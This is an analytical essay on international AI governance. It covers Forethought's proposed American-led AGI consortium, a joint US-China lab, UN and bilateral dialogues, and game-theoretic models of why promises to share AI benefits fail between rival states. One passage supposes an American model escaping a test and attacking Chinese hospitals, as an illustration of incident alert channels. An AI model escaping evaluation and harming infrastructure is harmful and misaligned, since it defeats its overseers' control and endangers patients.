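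MacAskill gives specific numbers in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an unfinished proposal whose details he expects to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would own the project as follows:

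| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, for sale in stages |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions would include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting the values that developers train it to follow. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could probably order one alone, though only within a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes to pass.

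The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, barely above two-thirds. If one of the eight dissented, the United States might need support from later members. Any four of the eight could also block a major decision, no matter how many votes supported it. These rules would limit American power considerably, because under a simple majority the other members, with 48% of the votes, could never block a decision.

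The two-thirds threshold could restrain the United States less than it appears to, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would meet the threshold alone. Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain it. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares.

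MacAskill expects the United States to accept these limits because the project would share the costs, bring in foreign researchers, secure its supply of chips and give it a near-monopoly on AGI. The allies would join because the likely alternative is an American project in which they have no say. He worries that the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and that a monopoly could concentrate power more than regulated competition between companies would.

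Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times the estimated number used to train GPT-4, without the project's approval. Countries outside the project that accepted the same limit would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits. A country that rejected the limit would lose all AI-related trade. A member that left to build a rival model would therefore face a heavy penalty, at least while the project's members controlled the supply of advanced chips.

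The largest member is harder to punish than the others. If the United States had seized INTELSAT's satellites, it would still have needed foreign ground stations to connect calls, but a trained AI model would work just as well after the foreign partners left. MacAskill therefore proposes putting half the project's computing power outside the United States, splitting the encrypted weights among the founding countries, and giving their leaders switches that shut down the data centres. If each leader could use a switch without the others' agreement, New Zealand's switch would give it much more power than its votes.

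The INTELSAT bargain also depended on an American lead that everyone expected to shrink. The draft treaty similarly postpones a permanent agreement, to no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might extend the American lead, which would leave the United States little reason to accept a smaller share by then.

### A joint laboratory for rivals

A consortium of American allies would not remove China's fear of losing the AI race, even if China were invited to join. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China develop AI together. They argue that a country that falls behind might attack the leader to stop it from gaining permanent military supremacy. They also consider disarmament unrealistic because giving up advanced AI would mean giving up its medical and economic benefits.

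Models are unusually easy to share because a country that gives away a copy can keep using its own. In principle, the United States and China could therefore develop AI separately and exchange their best models, so that neither gained a lasting advantage. But each could secretly keep its best model and hand over a worse one. China could test the model it received, but this would not show whether the United States had a better one.

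One proposal is to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would hire the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions that suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a country that could run 10,000 times fewer copies would gain little from having the same model.

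This plan makes secret development harder but does not rule it out. If most of the top researchers and chips are in the joint laboratory, fewer are left for a secret competitor. But researchers from the competitor's country could bring the joint laboratory's methods home, so the competitor could start from the shared model and try to improve on it. China and the United States would each still need some way to check for hidden data centres in the other country.

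Goldstein and Salib do not say which country would host the laboratory, what would prevent the host from seizing it, or how a country could leave. The table compares their plan with an exchange of models and with MacAskill's consortium.

| | Exchange of models | Joint US–China laboratory | American-led consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Each developer, plus copies of whatever the other hands over | Unclear, but perhaps each country holds its own version | The founders, in encrypted parts |
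| Who can leave? | Either country, by ending the exchange | Either country, probably with its researchers and their knowledge | Any member, but it may lose chips and AI-related trade |
| What stops the host from seizing the project? | Each country keeps its own laboratory | No stated safeguard | Data centres abroad, shutdown switches and divided weights |

If the United States hosted the laboratory and held the only copy of the weights, it could expel the Chinese researchers on the day training finished. China would have lost its money, the time of its best scientists, and perhaps its own leading company. China would be much safer with a copy of each model and half the computing power on its own soil, because it could keep using the latest model even if the United States seized the laboratory. But the division applies only to computing power for running models, so China might still lack the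 large cluster it needed to train the next one.

Giving both countries a full copy of the weights brings back the usual risks of theft and removal of safeguards. A consortium that divides the weights among its members reduces these risks, but the members depend on each other to keep the model running.

The idea seemed more natural when the United States and China looked close to equal. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an earlier argument by Goldstein and Salib (2025), started from the release of r1, a Chinese model that matched recent American ones. A country that believes it is well ahead has less reason to merge its best laboratory with a rival's. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve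 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). US policy lets China buy only second-tier American chips, which is very far from an equal division of computing power.

### What existing forums offer

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess research without prescribing policy. Their reports could help governments that have few AI specialists. At the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, small countries can raise concerns with the states that host the main developers. But neither body can make a developer delay a model or change a test.

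China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai. The announced aims were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and more coordinated rules. Work towards these aims could give members useful models and training, which are benefits in Justen's sense. Membership would also give them power only if China could not outweigh their votes and the organization's decisions bound Chinese laboratories.

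The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI directly, starting with trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and later scheduled another round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

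The plans for the dialogue include shared testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American model escaped from a test and began attacking Chinese hospitals, a quick warning would let the hospitals disconnect their systems. Sharing this information could be valuable, but the country responsible for the model would presumably decide whether to send the warning. Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Shared testing methods could help each country understand the other's results, but each could still release a model that did badly on the tests.

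President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but his quoted remarks on AI do not mention military decisions.

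Even if Trump and Xi both promised to keep humans in charge of military AI, neither country would gain a say in the other's decisions. Each government would judge for itself which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice might technically satisfy the promise. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

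## Why a promise to share weakens as one side gains power

Better monitoring would help with promises like the one Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen. But even a state that can see everything its rival does may doubt the rival's promise to share, because a side that becomes much stronger may no longer have a reason to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

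The idea comes from research on why states go to war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two states should almost always be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than a war would. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons they sometimes fail. States hide their strength and exaggerate their willingness to fight, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. And even states that understand each other perfectly may not trust each other to keep a bargain, because no higher authority will enforce it.

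Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the second reason covers more cases than Fearon thought. Powell points out that two states that want something only one of them can have, such as a holy city, could draw lots for it with the same odds that fighting would give them, and avoid the destruction of a war. But the loser might not accept the result.

### Why the stronger side stops paying

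Suppose the United States and China have to divide a pie worth 1 every year. The pie might stand for trade, technology or influence. Both value next year's pie at 90% of this year's, so the whole series of pies is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes every pie, but the damage costs each country 0.1 a year from then on. This year each has a 50% chance of winning. Next year American progress in AI will cut China's chance to 10%, where it will stay.

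If China and the United States fight now, each side can expect half of every year's pie minus 0.1, or 0.4 a year and 4 in total. An even split would give each side 5, so both should prefer it to war.

Next year, however, a war would give China only 0.1 of each pie on average, and the damage would cancel out that gain. The United States could then demand the whole pie, and China would gain nothing by fighting. China can therefore count on at most all of this year's pie from peace, which is worth 1, so it fights now, which is worth 4.

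The United States would like to prevent this. If it gave China this year's pie and slightly more than a third of every later one, China would do better than by fighting, and the United States would keep almost 6 instead of 4. But by next year China will have missed its best chance of winning. From then on, the United States would be giving up a third of each pie and getting nothing in return. China can foresee this, so it does not believe the promise.

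The published models differ from this example. In Fearon's model, war has a single fixed cost. In Powell's, war destroys a fraction of every later pie. The declining country also makes the offers, so it can keep much of what the two countries save by not fighting. The table uses the same odds for the example and both models.

| Model | Cost of war | Value to China of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth to China |
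|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1 a year to each country | 4 | 1 |
| Fearon | 0.1 to each country, once | 4.9 | 1.81 |
| Powell | A fifth of every pie | 4 | 3.52 |

China fights in every case, though in Powell's model the gap is small. If China's chance of winning fell by 10 percentage points a year for four years, instead of by 40 points at once, the United States could leave China the whole pie in each of those years. Peace would then be worth up to about 5.3 to China, more than it could get by fighting. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. A promise to share the gains from AI would therefore be much easier to believe if the leader's advantage grew over decades than if it appeared within a year.

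None of this requires bad intentions. The declining state in Fearon's account fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not a later attack by its rival. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pressed Germany's ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans without starting a war. Russia might have liked to promise moderation there, but nobody would have believed it would keep that promise once it was strong. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it alone caused the First World War, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

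### When the deal itself shifts the balance

A sharing agreement can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon suggests that they might have avoided a war neither wanted if Stalin had been able to commit to making no further demands.

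A recipient that closes its AI laboratories in return for later benefits makes the same kind of concession, because it gives up the strength that would have made the provider keep its promise. Powell discusses a later result of Fearon's, in which the states never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, though the weaker side keeps losing ground. A concession that changes the balance sharply can lead to war. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, it becomes certain only if the balance shifts by at least 25 percentage points at once. A recipient might therefore accept a modest limit on training runs but refuse to dissolve its best laboratory.

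Fearon also describes a remedy, in which a rising state gives away part of its new strength before its rival decides to attack. When one European power gained territory, for example, it sometimes allowed the others to make compensating gains. The equivalent in AI would be to hand over model weights or chips now instead of promising money later. This reasoning supports Justen's case for sharing power with rivals.

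### A race for 10,000 units

In these examples, the total to be shared is fixed. Advanced AI might make it much larger, which would increase both the value of a deal and the temptation to break it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a race in which the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. One of them is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which leaves it with 10,000 units and the other with 1.

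Both countries value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning the race leaves a country with 10,000 units, which have a value of 4, and losing leaves it with 1 unit, which has a value of 0. At even odds, the race has an average value of 2, the same as 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the race, and an even split would give it 5,000.

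Together the two countries need only 200 units to be as well off as in the race. A deal would gain them the other 9,800 units, 98% of the total. More generally, a country whose chance of winning is *p* needs 10⁴ᵖ units. As the United States pulls ahead, it demands more, China has to settle for less, and the gain from a deal shrinks.

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal, as a share of the total |
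|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both countries would accept an even split until the American chance of winning reached about 92%. Above that, the United States would insist on more than half, and at a 99% chance it would want a share of at least 91%.

Forethought concludes that rivals should make such deals early. Waiting may bring the odds closer to even, but on average it reduces the gain. For example, if the American chance is 80%, a deal gains the two countries about 8,400 units. If that chance is equally likely to move to 70% or 90% next year, the gain from a deal then would be about 9,350 at 70% or 6,000 at 90%, an average of roughly 7,700. The leader might still want to wait for better terms, but the follower could offer it a larger share to sign now.

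These results depend heavily on how governments value resources. A government that valued every unit equally and had an even chance of winning would value the race at 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to accept a deal worth 5,000. A deal appeals much more to governments that mainly want a secure share of the future than to those that want to dominate it.

Even a government that wanted the deal would later have a reason to break it. Suppose the United States agrees to an even split and then gains a decisive advantage anyway. Keeping its word would leave it with 5,000 units, which it values at about 3.7, while taking everything would give it 10,000, which it values at 4. The second 5,000 units add much less value than the first, but they are still worth having. A penalty would have to destroy more than half of the 10,000 units to remove the incentive to break the deal, and China would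 no longer be strong enough to impose one.

The same figures show how much trust a deal would need. Suppose China stops racing in return for a promise of 5,000 units, and will be left with 1 unit if the United States breaks that promise. If China is giving up an even chance of winning, it must think the United States is at least 54% likely to keep its word. If it is giving up only a 10% chance, it must think this at least 11% likely. A country that is far behind can accept a promise that is fairly unlikely to be kept because it has little to lose, but the leader also has less to gain from making one. Two equal rivals have the most to gain from a deal, but each must trust the other much more.

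An agreement with an expiry date would require less trust at the start. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But Forethought warns that if one country is much stronger when an AI agreement expires, the new terms will reflect its strength. Both countries might therefore race to become stronger as the date approached, and the agreement could collapse before it expired.

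### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest distinguish two reasons why a rival might doubt American promises about powerful AI. One, the "power shift" problem, is that today's evidence and penalties may matter little once the United States is much stronger. A government may honour its treaties now because it needs allies and trading partners, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if it needed neither. Penalties can also become less of a deterrent. A deposit of $1 trillion would be roughly 3% of American annual output today, but only 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

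The "type shift" problem is that a government's aims can change after it promises to share. In game theory, a player's "type" is a characteristic that others cannot observe, in this case how much the government would want to use a decisive advantage against its rivals. Standard signalling models assume that a player's type stays fixed, but governments get new leaders, and leaders can change their minds. Great power might itself make leaders more aggressive, and because no official has ever held power on this scale, past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would use it.

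Patell and Guest calculate how likely such a change must be before a rival attacks. The threshold is the harm a war would do to the rival divided by the harm of losing its sovereignty. If those harms are 10 and 100, the rival attacks when the chance of losing its sovereignty is above 10%. Suppose that each of the next three changes of American administration has a 5% chance of bringing in a government that would use its advantage to take away the rival's sovereignty. The combined chance is about 14%, so the rival attacks even though it trusts the present government completely.

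Britain faced both problems after 1945, since the United States no longer needed British scientists and Roosevelt was dead. A different successor might have shared more, but would also have had little to gain by it. A remedy for one problem may not solve the other. For example, a law that binds later presidents helps protect against changing aims, but a government that no longer needs its partners could repeal it.

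### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

Forethought assumes that one side wins the race outright, which may be unrealistic. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for what it calls a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Military capability must advance very quickly, or other states could keep pace or intervene. The AI must also undermine nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions to test the case for an AI race, and do not claim that they will hold.

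The nuclear condition is very hard to meet. A state that lost 99% of its 300 warheads in a surprise attack would still have three, enough to destroy three cities. An attacker would have to be confident that it could find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher, and stop whatever it missed, with systems it could never fully test beforehand. Patell and Guest consider it "not at all clear" that AI could give any country such an advantage.

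If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a small lead could very quickly grow into a large one. The lead could also shrink if the rival stole the leader's model or learned its methods.

Doubts about a decisive advantage make it less likely that a leader could threaten a nuclear rival's survival, but they do much less to make its promise to share benefits believable. A provider can stop payments or cut off a model without defeating anyone's nuclear forces, as the Fable order showed in June 2026. In the pie example, the United States broke its promise with a 90% chance of winning a war, and a smaller advantage could have been enough. The recipient depends on the provider still having a reason to pay, and the provider can lose that reason long before it could conquer anyone.

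### What a rival believes

A rival acts on what it expects of AI, which may be very different from what AI can do. An example shows why Patell and Guest think modest reassurance could prevent a war. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then gain one, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to destroy other states. The chance of all three is 15%, which is above the 10% threshold for an attack. If American assurances reduced the third figure to 30%, the combined chance would fall to 7.5%, and China would no longer have reason to attack, even though it would still think the assurances fairly likely to fail.

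Uncertainty about how much power AI will bring makes it easier to reassure a rival that is deciding whether to start a war. It helps a sharing agreement less, because a rival that doubts AI will make anyone very powerful will also doubt that the promised benefits will be large.

A rival may also overestimate the danger. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest cite. If rivals believe that companies and the government act together, a promise from either alone will not reassure them much.

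Patell and Guest also argue that a promise is easier to believe if the lead is temporary. If China expects to catch up within two years, it has to trust the United States for only two years, and the same president may be in office throughout. A permanent lead would require China to trust future US governments as well.

However, Powell's logic also applies to a leader that expects to lose its lead. In the pie example, suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning a war this year but will be back at even odds next year. Fighting now is worth 8 to it, while peace is worth at most 6.4 because China will soon be able to insist on a reasonable share. The United States would then have a reason to attack while it still could. Patell and Guest include this possibility in one of their models, where an aggressive state fears that its rival will develop its own powerful AI if it leaves its advantage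 unused. A temporary lead is therefore reassuring only if the leader can accept that others will catch up, or if war would do it too much damage.

### Whether a rival would attack first

Researchers disagree sharply about the risk of a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Katzke and Futerman think an AI race would make such an attack a serious danger. If governments believe that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, each must see a rival's project as a threat to its survival. A government might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

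They see three ways a country might race without a large risk of war. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, in which case the country cannot be sure that it will. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

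History gives this view some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Taylor counted only wars that happened, not the times when a declining power stayed at peace. In 1953, for example, President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely became unbearable, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. It never started one, and it lived with a huge Soviet arsenal for decades. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may be tempted to attack even when it can deter its rival, because deterrence is expensive.

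There are also practical reasons to doubt that a rival would attack American AI projects. It would have to be confident that the United States could soon gain a decisive advantage, and that it knew where the important data centres were. Destroying them might only delay the United States, which could rebuild with its allies' help and would then be at war with the attacker. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as losing the race, so their argument depends on the attacker expecting a limited war. An open attack on American territory therefore seems unlikely without very strong evidence of a decisive advantage. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more plausible because they take fewer resources and are easier to deny.

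A large advantage to striking first would increase the danger. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, patient states have no stable settlement once attacking, rather than being attacked, raises a country's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. AI-enabled cyber weapons might create such an advantage if they could disable an opponent's defences within minutes. But Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to worsen other causes of war than to cause war on their own.

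The promise to share is no safer when war would be too damaging for anyone to start. Suppose each country in the pie example lost 0.5 a year from war instead of 0.1. Fighting now would be worth nothing to China, so it would stay at peace, and the United States could still take every later pie. Nuclear weapons may make war between the United States and China too damaging for either to start. A country such as Ghana or Brazil, which could never threaten the United States with war, needs some other way to penalize the provider if it stops sharing.

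## Agreements that leave the recipient able to retaliate

A recipient that paused its own AI programme in exchange for benefits can penalize a provider that stops sharing, without military force, by restarting the programme and competing with the provider. That prospect may be enough to make the provider keep sharing. Such a deal is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it at every stage without an outside enforcer. China could make such a deal, and perhaps France or the United Arab Emirates could too, but Ghana could not because it has no frontier programme to restart.

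### How much patience a deal needs

Suppose the United States shares the benefits of AI with China every year, and China holds back its own AI development. The United States gets a payoff of *R* in each year that it keeps the deal. If it cheats, it gets a larger payoff, *T*, for one year. China then resumes racing, and the United States gets only *P* in every later year. China is following what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats and then never cooperates again.

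Whether this threat works depends on how much the United States cares about later years. The discount factor, *δ*, measures this. A government with a *δ* of 0.9 values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. Keeping the deal forever is worth *R* / (1 − *δ*), while cheating is worth *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). The United States therefore keeps the deal if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The fraction's numerator is the gain from a year of cheating, and its denominator is the drop in payoff once the punishment starts. With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 during punishment, as in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, the discount factor must be at least 0.5.

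Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units of resources gives some payoffs for AI: taking everything is worth 4, an even split is worth about 3.7, and a race at even odds is worth 2. The minimum discount factor is then (4 − 3.7) / (4 − 2), or about 0.15, so even a very impatient government would keep the deal. But a renewed race would be a milder punishment for the United States if it were more likely to win.

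| American chance of winning a renewed race | *P* | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 92.5% | 3.7 | No patience suffices |

The stronger side is more likely to cheat. In the last row, the United States expects to do as well in a race as under the deal, so China's threat would not deter it from cheating. The same condition applies to China, but a race would be so bad for China that it would need a discount factor of only about 0.08 at those odds to keep to the deal.

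The formula assumes that China notices the cheating and responds within a year. If it takes *n* years, *δⁿ* must reach the same minimum. At even odds, a five-year delay raises the required discount factor from 0.15 to about 0.68, and a ten-year delay raises it to 0.83. If cheating gives the United States a lead that China can never undo, China cannot punish it, and the United States cheats however patient it is.

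Trigger strategies also require time to carry out the threat. According to the lecture notes *Game Theory*, they work because the players expect that the game will, or at least may, continue. Suppose a president values next year at 95% of this year but thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will decide the race before then. The effective discount factor is then 0.38 (0.95 × 0.4), which is just high enough for the threat to work if the United States has an 80% chance of winning, but far too low if it has a 90% chance.

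### Sharing knowledge instead of cash

A recipient gradually loses its ability to retaliate if it stands still while the provider advances. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether the provider can prevent this by compensating the recipient with knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civil nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons.

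Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, that collect "basic" AI discoveries over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leader then decides how many of its extra discoveries to give the laggard. Any new discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

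A state gets the full value of a discovery that only it has, and half the value of one that both states have. If each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, a leader with five discoveries gets 3.15 per period and a laggard with three of those five gets 1.35.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. After the next discovery, the leader has six discoveries and the laggard has four, so their payoffs rise to 3.6 and 1.8. The leader could get 4.05 by sharing nothing, but the laggard would then start racing. While the deal lasts, the laggard saves the cost of research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

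The gap stays at two discoveries, so the laggard is as dangerous a competitor after 20 periods as it was at the start. If the leader paid cash instead, the gap would grow with every discovery. At some point the laggard would be too far behind to race, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would leave the deal while it could still race. The leader would then stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal would collapse before it started. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

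Stafford and Trager find that cash deals break down when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, the laggard may expect payments to continue for so long that it accepts cash. In some cases only a cash deal works. API access also compensates the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. It would have the same weakness as cash, because a country that only uses a foreign model falls further behind in building its own.

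The knowledge deal still leaves the laggard without a share of transformative AI. The leader hands over nothing for its last discovery, and in the model the laggard has no further moves once the race ends. The laggard agrees because it receives useful knowledge along the way and can keep it. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative, so the deal would last 25 periods on average. A recipient that wants a share of the windfall afterwards needs some other guarantee.

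### Neither too close nor too far behind

In the model, a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far behind if basic AI discoveries are worth little, because the laggard then has no reason to do research. If accidents are harmful enough, a leader may also share with a distant laggard just to stop it from causing them.

When basic discoveries are worth more, the laggard does research no matter how far behind it is, and the leader agrees to share only if the laggard has a real chance of winning. But a laggard that is very close would rather race. A deal therefore needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In the example above, with a value of 0.9 per discovery, the laggard refuses a deal if it is one discovery behind, both states accept if the gap is two, and the leader refuses if the gap is three or more.

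Higher stakes can make this deal possible. The example assumes that whoever loses the race loses 4 in every period. If that loss is only 1, the leader refuses to share at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. With a loss of 4, the leader is willing to share with a laggard that is two behind, and a laggard that far behind accepts. But if basic discoveries are valuable enough, both sides want to race and no deal is possible at any gap.

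These numbers don't show whether China is now at the right distance from the United States. Nobody knows how many "discoveries" separate two countries, or how much each is worth. A country can also be close in algorithms and far behind in chips. The model is more useful for showing how a deal might fail over time. If American laboratories pulled ahead because they had much more compute, the gap could become too large for the deal to work, even if it was the right size at the start and the United States kept sharing ideas.

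Each state must also be able to tell, at least roughly, when the other has cheated. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly and keep receiving the leader's knowledge, so it risks little unless an accident exposes it. It still prefers to comply if accidents are likely or costly enough, or if transformative AI is far enough away. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one older discovery at fixed intervals. This can work, but a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so it ends the deal.

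### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

A recipient of knowledge becomes a stronger competitor if the deal breaks down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how the distance between competitors affects safety when there is no deal. In its model, each state chooses when to deploy a powerful technology. Deploying early might win the race or cause a disaster for everyone, while waiting lets a state learn to use the technology more safely.

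The result depends on enmity, where 1 again means that losing is as bad as a disaster. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that if the laggard deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and the leader wins otherwise. Catching up would raise the laggard's chance of winning to 39% and reduce the chance of disaster to 1%.

| Enmity | Laggard's choice while behind | Choice after catching up | Effect on the risk of disaster |
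|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Waits and loses | Deploys | Rises from 0% to 1% |
| 0.6 | Deploys | Deploys | Falls from 10% to 1% |

With low enmity, the laggard accepts defeat until it has a reasonably safe way to compete, so helping it catch up creates a new risk. With high enmity, the laggard is already willing to gamble, and helping it makes the gamble safer. In the full model, this second result holds only if the laggard is also capable enough to have a decent chance of winning. A hostile but very weak state stays out of the race, and becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up.

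Sharing safety knowledge can backfire in a similar way. If a military hesitates to deploy an autonomous weapon because it is unreliable, a partial fix may lead it to go ahead while the weapon is still quite dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem when enmity between states is high, since they may then deploy the weapon even without the fix.

The deal proposed in *The IAEA Solution* avoids some of these dangers because the laggard stops doing research and the gap stays constant. But the laggard enforces the deal by threatening to resume racing, and the knowledge that makes this threat believable also makes the laggard more capable if it has to carry it out. If the provider paid in cash instead, it would face a weaker rival if the deal failed. A provider that expects the deal to last only a few years may therefore have a good reason to offer cash, though the recipient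 has reason to refuse it because it would be left weaker.

### Balanced growth, small steps and fixed terms

Two countries with similar AI capabilities could both keep developing AI and agree to grow at the same rate. If the United States built more data centres than the agreement allowed, China could build more too. Forethought suggests such an arrangement as a way to enforce a division of future resources. It works if each side can see what the other has, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

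The condition about decisive acts may require the countries to stay vulnerable to each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it had started. An AI agreement might similarly leave each side able to disable the other's data centres. Forethought worries that this balance would be fragile because a country could secretly develop the technology for a breakaway. Equal numbers of chips would also do little to preserve the balance if one country found a training method ten times more efficient.

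Another approach is to divide a large exchange into small steps. Suppose China agrees to close ten data centres in return for ten deliveries of medical AI systems. If China closes all ten first, the United States could withhold all ten deliveries. If China instead waits for a delivery after each closure before closing the next data centre, it risks only one data centre at a time.

After the tenth and last closure, the United States has nothing more to gain and may withhold the tenth delivery. China can foresee this and refuse the tenth closure. The ninth delivery then becomes the last one, and the same problem arises at each earlier step, back to the first. The parties can avoid this if the last step leaves something valuable to lose, such as maintenance and updates that the United States provides for as long as China complies.

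China also needs to be able to reverse its steps. It could restart an idle data centre within days, but might need years to rebuild a research team that had dispersed. Suppose the US starts with a 50% chance of winning a renewed race, and each data centre China closes permanently raises that chance by five percentage points. A US government with a discount factor of 0.9 would still keep the deal after eight closures, when its chance is 90%, but would rather race after nine, when it is 95%. China should therefore stop at eight and keep its last two data centres.

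Fixed-term deals can break down in the same way as a series of steps. If a deal ends after ten years, neither side has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Both expect this, so the promise of cooperation in year ten can't reward good behaviour in year nine. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* show that this reasoning leads both players to cheat in every round if they know which round is the last.

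Real governments are not always so consistent, and they may expect to renew a deal. A rolling term would help more. For example, the United States and China could agree each year to extend a five-year agreement by another year, so that it always had about five years left. If one side refused, the other would have several years to prepare, though both might start racing immediately.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

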